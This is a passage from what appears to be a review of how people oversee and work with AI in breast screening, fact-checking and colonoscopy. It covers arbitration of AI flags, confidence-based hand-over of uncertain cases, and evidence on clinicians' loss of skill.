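| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

The panel recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women it recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. Since 22% of them had cancer, many of the AI-flagged women the panel did not recall may have had it too, and perhaps the panel should have recalled more of them.

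The figures do not prove that the panel was biased against the AI, because they describe the women it recalled, and the question is about the women it did not recall. Suppose the panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it judges to be 3% or more. If radiologists mostly flag borderline cases, the panel will recall a fair number of them and find few cancers. If the AI flags a few striking cases and many harmless calcium deposits, the panel will recall only the striking cases, many of which will be cancers. An unbiased panel could therefore produce figures like these. Dembrower and colleagues make the related point that the AI may pick up signs that are less obvious to a radiologist.

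Follow-up could show whether the panel was stricter with the AI than with colleagues. It was if well over 3% of the women it dismissed after an AI flag later turned out to have had a detectable cancer. Dembrower and colleagues planned an analysis of interval cancers but do not appear to have published it. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 3.9% of the 2,400 women whose AI flags the arbitrators dismissed had a cancer within 39 months, but only about 2% had one that the AI had marked correctly. The 2% figure is close enough to 3% to leave the question open.

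The table is stronger evidence that the panel trusted colleagues too much. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panel recalled more than half of the women, and only 1 in 40 of those had cancer. Doubting colleagues when they raise a false alarm may be as valuable a skill for an arbitrator as believing the AI when it correctly flags a mammogram.

A German study suggests what happens when a panel is more generous to the AI. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had an AI read the mammograms of 15,356 women alongside two radiologists. A consensus conference then reviewed whatever any of the three had flagged. The AI alone accounted for 861 of the cases, which led to 149 recalls and 10 cancers. GEMINI's panel also reviewed cases that only the AI wanted to recall, apart from some that one reader had flagged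 and a third had already cleared:

| Cases flagged only by the AI | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| GEMINI | 4.1% | 20% | 8 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | 17% | 7% | 12 |

The German panel recalled about four times the share of these women that the other panels did, but found only slightly more cancers per 1,000. This counts against the idea that strict panels dismiss many detectable cancers. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different AIs, set to different thresholds, on different groups of women. None of the three studies yet shows how many cancers the panels missed.

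#### Reviewers who know the mark came from an AI

Sossavi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether radiologists treat an AI's opinion differently from another radiologist's. Four radiologists each reviewed the mammograms of all 220 women, with a first reader's marks that came at random from either an AI or one of five other radiologists. They also randomized whether the reviewer knew the source. All marks were plain boxes, so their appearance did not reveal it.

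When the first read was wrong, the reviewers had about twice the odds of correcting it if it came from the AI. This could be because they were more sceptical of the AI or because its errors were easier to spot. The types of error favour the second explanation:

| What the AI had wrongly marked | Corrected by the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Large calcium deposits | 63% |
| Small calcium deposits | 46% |
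| Harmless masses | 21% |

The reviewers were most willing to overrule the AI when they could see for themselves that it was wrong. Large deposits are usually harmless and easy to recognise, and few radiologists would flag them, but a harmless mass can look much like a cancer.

Reviewers also corrected AI errors more often when they knew that an AI had made the marks, in 19.1% of readings compared with 13.6% when they did not know. All had read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which helps only someone who knows that the marks are the AI's. They dismissed 13 of the AI's correct marks, mostly on small or subtle cancers, 7 when they knew the source and 6 when they did not. The extra scepticism therefore seems to have fallen mainly on wrong marks. Reviewers dismissed no correct marks by a human first reader, even when they did not know who had made them.

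The reviewers improved on the AI, raising specificity from 71.5% to 79.5% and sensitivity from 83.6% to 85.2%. They still did worse than reviewers who started from a radiologist's marks, because this AI produced so many false alarms. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening, which may have made everyone more alert, and nobody could look at earlier mammograms. The results are therefore better evidence of the differences between the groups than of how many errors a reviewer would catch in a clinic.

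#### Cancers that had already been through arbitration

Four of the 11 extra cancers in GEMINI had already gone to arbitration before the AI's opinion was used. The two original readers had disagreed about whether to recall these women, and a third had decided against it. Senior readers then looked again, this time with the AI's marks, and decided to recall them.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the AI. The new panel had two or three people, while the first arbitration had one, and it was told to recall women even for subtle changes. A panel with the same instructions but no AI might have found some of the four. The cases do show that arbitrators wrongly dismiss human readers as well as AI.

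### Cancers that only people or only the AI find

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the same Google system as Warren and colleagues on past mammograms from 115,973 women. They compared two human readers with one human reader plus the AI. The human-AI pair detected 231 cancers that the two human readers missed, and missed 40 that they detected. Of those 40, 35 were of a type the researchers class as high risk.

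The AI could add 231 cancer detections if arbitrators accepted its correct flags, but the evidence from Warren and colleagues suggests that they would dismiss many of them. The loss of 40 detections is more certain, because a second human reader found those cancers and the AI did not. A hospital that replaces the second reader with AI would depend on the first reader to find cancers like these.

Lehnen and colleagues report that their AI found 102 of 115 cancers, while an average radiologist found about 88. Ten cancers were found only because of the AI. Nine of those were invasive, all of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, which tend to spread through the breast without forming a clear lump, while the average radiologist flagged about 7.

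The radiologists caught 13 cancers that the AI missed. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type without the three features that many breast cancer drugs target. The average radiologist found about 10 of the 12 triple-negative cancers and the AI found 8, a difference that could be due to chance. If the AI had replaced one of the two radiologists, the programme would have found the AI's 10 additional cancers but missed four or five others.

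The kind of human skill that would help depends on how the AI missed the cancer. Eight of the 13 missed cancers had a score of 9, one point below the level that sent a case to the panel. A lower threshold would have caught those but also raised more false alarms. In another case, the AI gave the top score because of something in the wrong breast. The other four had scores of 7 or less, and three of those were triple-negative. Lowering the threshold slightly would not have caught these four, so someone had to find them by searching the images.

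AI systems differ in which cancers they miss. In Lehnen and colleagues' study, more than half of the invasive cancers that only the AI found were small. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined a different company's AI and found that it missed small cancers. The median size was 9 mm for cancers the AI missed and 21 mm for those people missed. That study covered only 26 cancers, and it counted a cancer as missed by people if just one of several readers had failed to recall it. Still, an arbitrator who had learned from one system that AI is good at finding small cancers might be badly wrong about another.

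### The skills an arbitrator needs

#### Comparing with earlier images

A spot that has looked the same for years is less worrying than one that has just appeared. GEMINI's panel gave this lack of change as its reason for 54% of its dismissals. Neither GEMINI's AI nor the one Warren and colleagues studied used earlier images, so the arbitrators had information that the AI lacked.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues found that the AI did especially well with women attending their first screening, who have no earlier images. It would have recalled 7.1% of these women, against 11.8% for the first human reader, and found slightly more cancers. At later screenings, the AI recalled more women than the readers did. Much of the readers' advantage in dismissing false alarms therefore seems to come from comparing new images with earlier ones.

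Comparing a mammogram with earlier images can also mislead arbitrators. They overruled the AI's recall of 93 women who had cancer. Of these women, 75% had earlier images, compared with 51% of all women who went to arbitration in the AI version. The arbitrators may have found a lack of visible change reassuring when a cancer was growing too slowly to show any. Some may also have dismissed the AI's recall because they knew it had not analysed the earlier images. An arbitrator needs to know how much reassurance an unchanged image gives, and these studies did not test that.

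AI may not take over the job of comparing scans with earlier ones just by getting access to the same images. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which adding earlier scans made no significant difference to an AI's accuracy. Either that AI used the earlier scans poorly or they help less than readers believe.

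#### Judging a mark that comes without reasons

The AI that Warren and colleagues studied drew boxes on mammograms but gave no score or type of abnormality, whereas a human reader can write down what looked wrong. Arbitrators had to work out what might have triggered each box, and boxes in the wrong place made this harder. In the 93 cancer cases that arbitrators wrongly dismissed, the AI had drawn an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, compared with 0.52 across all the women with cancer.

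An AI's box can be a useful hint even when it is in the wrong place. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues found that when the AI correctly flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88% of the time but the exact spot only 58% of the time. An arbitrator who looks only inside the box would miss some cancers that a search of the whole breast might reveal, though that takes longer. GEMINI's panel spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of its cases. It found 3 of the 11 cancers that quickly, so some marks are easy to confirm, but nobody yet knows how many it dismissed too quickly.

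Sometimes the best judgement is that a mammogram is not enough to tell whether a woman has cancer. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial, which took women whose mammograms readers had cleared but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that what the trial called early detection failure was less than a fifth as common among the women who had the scan, though nobody had to see a cancer on their mammograms. The trial used a different AI, built to choose women for MRI, and scanners and staff are scarce. But when an AI picks up signs of cancer that people cannot see, another test may do more good than a better arbitrator.

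#### Weighing the AI's record

Arbitrators also have to know how far to trust an AI's flag. Before their study, Warren and colleagues had the 22 readers watch a ten-minute video and go through 100 cases that showed the AI's decision and the correct answer. Only one reader had used AI before. After the study, 21 readers answered a survey. Twelve said the AI was unreliable because it flagged too many calcium deposits, and 12 said it was unreliable in cases with earlier images. Both views seem reasonable. In the study by Sossavi and colleagues, calcium deposits accounted for nearly half of another AI's false alarms.

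New X-ray machines or a new threshold can change how much weight a reader should give the AI's flags. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran the AI alongside live screening at two services without using its results. It would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, far more than the readers did, because the researchers had set its threshold using images from years earlier. They had to raise the threshold after about two weeks. In their older data, the AI recalled 6.3% of women whose images came from one model of X-ray machine and 10.9% of women whose images came from the newer model that replaced it.

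Arbitrators can also learn quickly from the assessment clinic when they have recalled a healthy woman because of the AI, but they may never connect a later cancer with a correct flag they dismissed. Years of arbitration could therefore make them increasingly dismissive of the AI, even if dismissing it was often a mistake. Warren and colleagues suggest giving readers feedback on the AI's predictions and the actual outcomes. To correct this bias, the feedback would have to include the flags that arbitrators dismissed.

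## Giving people only the cases the AI is unsure of

An arbitrator has to decide in each case whether to believe the AI. Confidence-based hand-over takes that decision away from people by using a fixed rule to let the AI decide the cases it is sure of and send people the rest.

### How a hand-over rule works

The rule needs a confidence score for each case. One way to get it is to ask the AI the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. If the AI judges a sentence accurate in 24 of 40 answers and inaccurate in the other 16, its verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.60.

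Someone then has to choose a confidence threshold, using past cases with known answers that people and the AI have judged separately. The AI usually does better than people when its confidence is high, but people may do better when it is low. The best threshold is the confidence level at or below which people are more accurate than the AI. A threshold that looks best on one set of cases will usually do slightly worse on new ones, so it should be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. After that, every case at or below the threshold goes to people, and their answers replace the AI's.

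The gain in accuracy over using the AI alone is the share of cases handed to people, multiplied by the difference between people's accuracy and the AI's on those cases. People can therefore be less accurate than the AI overall and still improve the result.

Computer scientists call it selective prediction when a system may decline to answer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting cases. In the related field of learning to defer, the system also estimates how well the person would do. This helps it avoid handing over cases that are hard for everyone, which would gain nothing. According to *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), Madras and others framed learning to defer in 2018 as a way to make joint decisions more accurate and fairer, and Mozannar and Sontag introduced a way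 to train the AI and the hand-over rule together.

Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) point out in *No Need for Learning to Defer?* that existing methods for making that estimate need many training cases labelled by every expert, and must be retrained when the experts change. Their own method needs no such training and used up to 91% fewer labels per expert in tests on images.

Even a perfect rule for handing over cases can only pick the AI's answer or the person's. Suppose a diagnosis depends on a scan that only the AI has analysed and a symptom that only the doctor has heard about. Neither can be sure alone, and choosing between their answers doesn't combine the two facts. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows this limit in a simulated task where the machine sees one clue and the expert sees the other.

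### A test on 1,918 sentences

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested hand-over at Google DeepMind on the task of checking whether a chatbot's sentences are true, a job AI companies need done. The 1,918 sentences came from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the majority rating counted as the truth.

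The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and measured the AI's confidence by how much the rest agreed. They also recruited 475 people from Prolific who had no particular training in fact-checking. Each sentence got about 5.5 ratings from them, and the most common rating counted as the human answer.

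The last column of this table is calculated from the other two:

| Accuracy | All 1,918 sentences | 280 with AI confidence of 0.62 or less | Other 1,638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| Hand-over at 0.62 | 89.3% | 71.3% | 92% |

The 280 sentences are 14.6% of the total, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on them. Giving these sentences to people therefore raises the system's accuracy by 1.6 points (14.6% of 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%. People were also less accurate on these sentences than on the rest, but their accuracy fell much less than the AI's. An appendix lists people's overall score in this round as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would still be lower than the AI's.

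Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% may be slightly too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 gave better results than the AI alone, so a lucky choice probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The AI's confidence also tracked its accuracy fairly well, unlike in the study by Shi and colleagues, where rules of this kind produced no gain on average.

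People supplied about 1,540 ratings for the 280 sentences, and the system got about 30 more sentences right. Each additional correct answer therefore took roughly 50 ratings, or two hours of work.

### What to show the people who take over

On the 280 sentences, the AI was less accurate than the people it might assist, so its help could easily have made them worse. Jain and colleagues tried nine forms of help, each with a separate group of about 70 people, and compared them with a group that had none. These figures are for individual raters, and those marked "about" are estimates from the published statistics:

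| What raters saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | Higher | About 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 43% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | About 46% |
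| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

The fullest explanations helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Quoted evidence without the AI's reasoning or verdict raised accuracy when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Overall, it raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3%, the only reliable improvement among the nine forms of help tested. With that many tested, there was perhaps a one-in-ten chance that one would look this good by luck.

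A quotation can be useful even when the AI has misread it. In an example from Jain and colleagues, the claim is that strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs. One quotation says that adults need 40 mg a day, and another says that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg. A rater can compare the two numbers and reach a conclusion without knowing what the AI concluded. This also partly avoids the limit on choosing between finished answers, because the person is judging the evidence the AI found.

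The opposing arguments may have failed because they were too long. They gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest form of help, and raters may have ignored it. Every form of help made raters slower. Paying raters a bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following wrong verdicts.

These groups gave too few ratings per sentence for a majority vote to improve on individual answers, so Jain and colleagues ran the evidence version again with 264 people. On the 280 sentences, individual raters scored 75.1%, the majority vote scored 84.5%, and the whole system scored 91.3%, the best result in the study. However, people from the earlier rounds could take part again, and practice affected scores.

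### Practised raters no longer needed the help

In a later round, people from the same pool rated the sentences again. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 that the AI was unsure of. They were now almost as accurate on those 280 as people had been with the AI's evidence.

| Later round | Accuracy of the whole system |
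|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| Hand-over, people without help | 90.3% |
| Hand-over, people with evidence | 90.5% |
| Hand-over, people with the AI's full output | 88.9% |

Evidence no longer made a reliable difference. Showing people the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, reduced individual accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. Giving people only the cases the AI was unsure of still worked in every version.

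Much of the earlier jump from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. Practice helped these raters about as much as the best form of assistance did. As raters improve, deferring to a wrong verdict also does more harm, because they give up a better answer of their own. An organisation that tests an assistant on beginners could easily go on to give it to experienced staff whose judgements it makes worse.

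### Hand-over in Dutch breast screening

Researchers at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, led by Sarah Verboom, applied the same idea to mammograms from 41,469 past examinations of 15,522 women. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal where the study appeared, describes it in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025).

The AI estimated the probability of cancer for each examination and the uncertainty of that estimate. The uncertainty is needed because a neural network can give an extreme probability and still be wrong. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when a probability is near 50%. When uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the examination as usual. In MASAI, by contrast,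 at least one radiologist read every examination.

Verboom's team chose the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half, a safer procedure than the one in the fact-checking study:

| | Ordinary double reading | Hand-over |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

Here, handing only the uncertain cases to radiologists saved work without improving accuracy. On the examinations it was certain about, the AI caught 85.4% of cancers, while double reading caught 88.9%. Saving work is a reasonable aim when radiologists are scarce, but this result does not show a human-AI team outperforming its better member.

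The rule would have missed one cancer that the original screening found. A 52-year-old woman had small calcium deposits in her right breast. The first radiologist saw nothing suspicious, but the second did, and arbitration led to her recall. The AI classified her as healthy with high confidence, so under the rule no radiologist would have checked her images.

If a programme adopted this rule, the AI would make 19% of its recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom told RSNA that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and that radiologists could also check the AI's recalls. The researchers go further in the study itself, in a passage quoted by the medical news site AJMC, and propose leaving only the confident, low-risk examinations to the AI.

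*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* pooled studies in which an AI triaged or referred examinations. It found almost no change in cancer detection and 11% fewer recalls, but the thresholds had been tuned to match past sensitivity. No one yet knows how a hand-over rule performs in live screening. The Dutch team's next step is a prospective study in a programme that screens 84,000 women, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

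### Confident errors and a shrinking share

In the fact-checking study, the AI made about 236 errors. About 111 were among the 280 sentences that went to people, and the other 125 were among the sentences the AI kept, so more than half of its errors never reached a person. Even if people had correctly judged every sentence they received, the system would have scored only 93.5%.

Sending more sentences to people would not fix this, because people made about twice as many errors as the AI on the sentences it was confident about. A score based on repeated answers also can't be used to detect an error that the AI makes every time.

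Breast screening gives an idea of how much harm confident errors could do when the AI is good. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists could see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, but they still read them. They found 20 cancers among these 154,891 examinations, about one in 7,700. A programme might accept missing that many cancers to save time, but it would first have to know the rate, which it can only learn by having people read some of the examinations the AI would otherwise handle alone.

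The benefit of hand-over also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI in the fact-checking study had been unsure of only 3% of sentences, and people had kept their 10.8-point lead on those, the gain would have been 0.3 points instead of 1.6. A test set of the same size would have contained only 58 such sentences, too few to distinguish that lead from chance. The lead might also disappear, since a better AI could overtake people even on the cases it is unsure of. An organisation could then keep paying people without noticing that they make its results slightly worse.

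### How people judge a list of hard cases

Estimates of what hand-over can achieve usually rely on answers people gave to unselected cases. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people do as well once they are part of the system. Their task was to tell whether a photograph from a motion-triggered camera in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had been right 96.1% of the time and the AI 97.2%.

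The AI gave each photograph a score from 0 (no animal) to 1 (animal), and the rule gave people the photographs that scored between a lower and an upper threshold. The researchers searched for the thresholds that gave the best accuracy within a limit on how many photographs people could review. They settled on giving people 1% of the photographs. At that rate, people would spend at most about 3 hours on a month's photographs, compared with 302 hours if they checked them all.

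They then had 198 people from Prolific judge 80 of the handed-over photographs, chosen so that the AI was right on half. People were right 58.4% of the time when they had no information about the AI, and did no better than guessing on the photographs that the AI got wrong. These were different people from the volunteers, and the photographs were an especially hard selection, but the drop shows that a person's general accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases a rule will send them. Verboom told Allegretto in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists in the Dutch study also made more mistakes on examinations that the AI was unsure of.

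Telling people that the AI had deferred to them raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they concentrated harder. Showing them the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy, mostly by misleading them on the photographs the AI had got wrong. Bondi and colleagues warn that these effects may not carry over to other tasks.

One such task is treating patients who are short of breath. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of patients who might have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these. An AI rated the likelihood of each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers hid its wrong ratings and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". These results are for the conditions on which the AI was wrong, plus a few correct ratings that the researchers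 also hid to imitate an imperfect rule:

| | No AI | AI's ratings shown | AI defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferring stopped the AI from prompting unneeded treatment. But clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw wrong ratings, even though each had confirmed that a deferral was not an opinion. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a deferral to mean the patient didn't have the condition, or that the conditions the AI still rated came more easily to mind. Among clinicians who had used such tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. The experienced users may have learned what a deferral means,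 but they were also older and more often physicians. The problem may be smaller when a rule defers whole cases, because then nothing else on the screen draws attention away.

A list with more positive cases than usual can also change people's judgement. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women without telling the radiologists that half of the women had cancer.

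| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common on this list and began recalling women on weaker signs. They found more cancers but raised false alarms for a third of the healthy women. Some of the change could have other causes, since the study radiologists had no earlier images and no real woman would suffer from a needless recall. When they later saw the AI's marks and scores, which were set for ordinary screening, their judgments moved closer to the AI's and they detected a net 23 fewer cancers.

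This shift does not necessarily happen under every hand-over rule. In the Dutch study, cancer was no more common among the examinations the AI was unsure of (8.6 per 1,000) than among those it was certain about (9.8 per 1,000). If the AI kept only the examinations it confidently rated low-risk, the radiologists' list would contain about 13 cancers per 1,000, by a rough calculation from the published figures, which is still far below half. Rules that select examinations by how suspicious they look could produce a list with a much higher share of cancers, and the people reading it would need regular figures on their recalls to notice that their standards had shifted.

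### Asking for a person's answer first

When people must see the AI's verdict, an organisation can ask them to commit to their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and similar measures, known as cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The measures reduced over-reliance on the AI more than explanations did. But people liked them less, and they mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

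Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such measures did not reduce how much AI recommendations influenced judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In the trial described in *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion did no better overall than those who saw it first, and they scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps.

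In that trial, clinicians who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case. The AI was instructed to ignore these answers and analyse the case independently, but its analysis still seemed to lean towards them. A second opinion obtained this way is less useful than it appears. To keep the two opinions separate, the software has to withhold the person's answer from the AI too.

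When the AI hands over a case, the rule has already determined that the person's answer will count, so reviewers don't need to see the AI's verdict. Leaving it out is a simpler protection against a wrong verdict than having reviewers answer before they see it, though answering first is still useful for measuring reviewers.

### The skills that remain

People who receive only the AI's uncertain cases don't need to know when to overrule it. As long as they aren't shown its verdicts, they don't need to know its typical errors or be able to resist its verdicts. They also don't have to be good at the cases the AI handles. The raters in the fact-checking study were clearly worse than the AI on the other 1,638 sentences, but this did no harm because the AI handled those.

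People need to be better than the AI on the cases they receive, which are often hard for humans too. The fact-checking raters had to compare a quotation with a claim, and they got better at it with practice. Clinicians have to understand that they can't infer anything about the patient from a deferral. Radiologists would still need nearly their full reading skill, because the Dutch rule left them with 62% of examinations and no marks to guide them.

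Someone also has to audit the cases the AI keeps, which requires more skill than judging the cases it hands over. Raters who are right on about 82% of the sentences the AI is confident about cannot check an AI that is right on 92% of them, because most of their objections would be mistaken. Jain and colleagues could count the AI's confident errors only because trained fact-checkers had labelled every sentence. An organisation that dismissed its fact-checkers could keep handing uncertain cases to people, but it would no longer know where to set the confidence threshold when the AI changed.

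## How skills fade under AI assistance, and how to keep and test them

An organisation that relies on people to check its AI has to keep those people good at checking, and working with the AI may make that harder. They can get worse at the task when they do it without the AI, or worse at catching the AI's errors while it is running. People who start out with an AI may never learn the task at all. Each possibility needs its own test:

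| What people may lose | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Performance without the AI | Switch the AI off and compare people with their own earlier results |
| The ability to catch the AI's errors | Leave the AI on and compare how many of its errors people correct at the start and months later |
| The chance to learn the task | Take the AI away from people who learned with it and compare them with people who learned without it |

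### Polish doctors on the days without AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced an AI that marked suspected growths on live video. The centres were part of a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had nearly 28 years of experience on average. The study compared the three months before the AI was introduced with the three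 months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after its introduction.

| | Before the AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without the AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to an AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it.

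However, other things besides the AI changed between the two periods. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They then did almost twice as many of the examinations the study counted, on slightly younger patients. The reason for referral is unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. The doctors may also have hurried more, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking.

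The results with the AI on make it more likely that the patients changed. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a trial in which the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If it did so here, doctors who had lost no skill would have found adenomas in about 21% of the later patients without it (25.3 / 1.2), close to the actual 22.4%. This assumes that the doctors searched as carefully as ever when the AI was on, which is in doubt.

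Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had grown worse at working without it. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026), a study of 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, provides evidence against this as a full explanation. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received an AI and slipped from 51.8% to 51.1% at control hospitals. The control hospitals did not receive the devices, so using AI on other days is unlikely to have harmed their doctors' performance.

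The Polish drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. Rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high score to be followed by a more ordinary one. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per examination (0.062 before and 0.063 after).

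If the drop was real, three months seems too short for doctors to forget what they had learned over decades. A lapse in attention is more plausible, and attention can return quickly. The 1,443 examinations behind the headline figure all took place with the AI off, so they don't measure how well these doctors noticed growths that the AI had missed, or how well they dismissed harmless folds that it had marked.

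#### The published replies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and pay more attention to others, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals do not preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. The idea is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else.

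In a letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that the true loss could be larger, because the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which look different from adenomas and are harder to spot. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that this was possible and needed a trial, and described their own study as hypothesis-generating.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

In 2026 a Norwegian study took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not necessarily an adenoma) of at least 5 mm:

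| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed reliably better or worse after using the AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the doctors in their study had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori co-wrote both studies.

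The Norwegian result is reassuring but doesn't rule out some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. For the inexperienced doctors, an average of about 17 months passed between the first phase and the last. They should have improved through practice alone in that time, so an unchanged score could hide a loss. Three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

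A Japanese study by Okumura and others fits the idea of a temporary effect less well. Its doctors switched between examinations with and without AI, as the Polish doctors did, but their detection rate without AI did not fall over three years. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, notes that doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved, while the others stayed level. It also notes that the study took place at one centre and that the AI's developers were on the team. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

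*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Experienced doctors may do somewhat worse when they work without an AI they usually use, but nobody has established this, and there is little sign of lasting damage.

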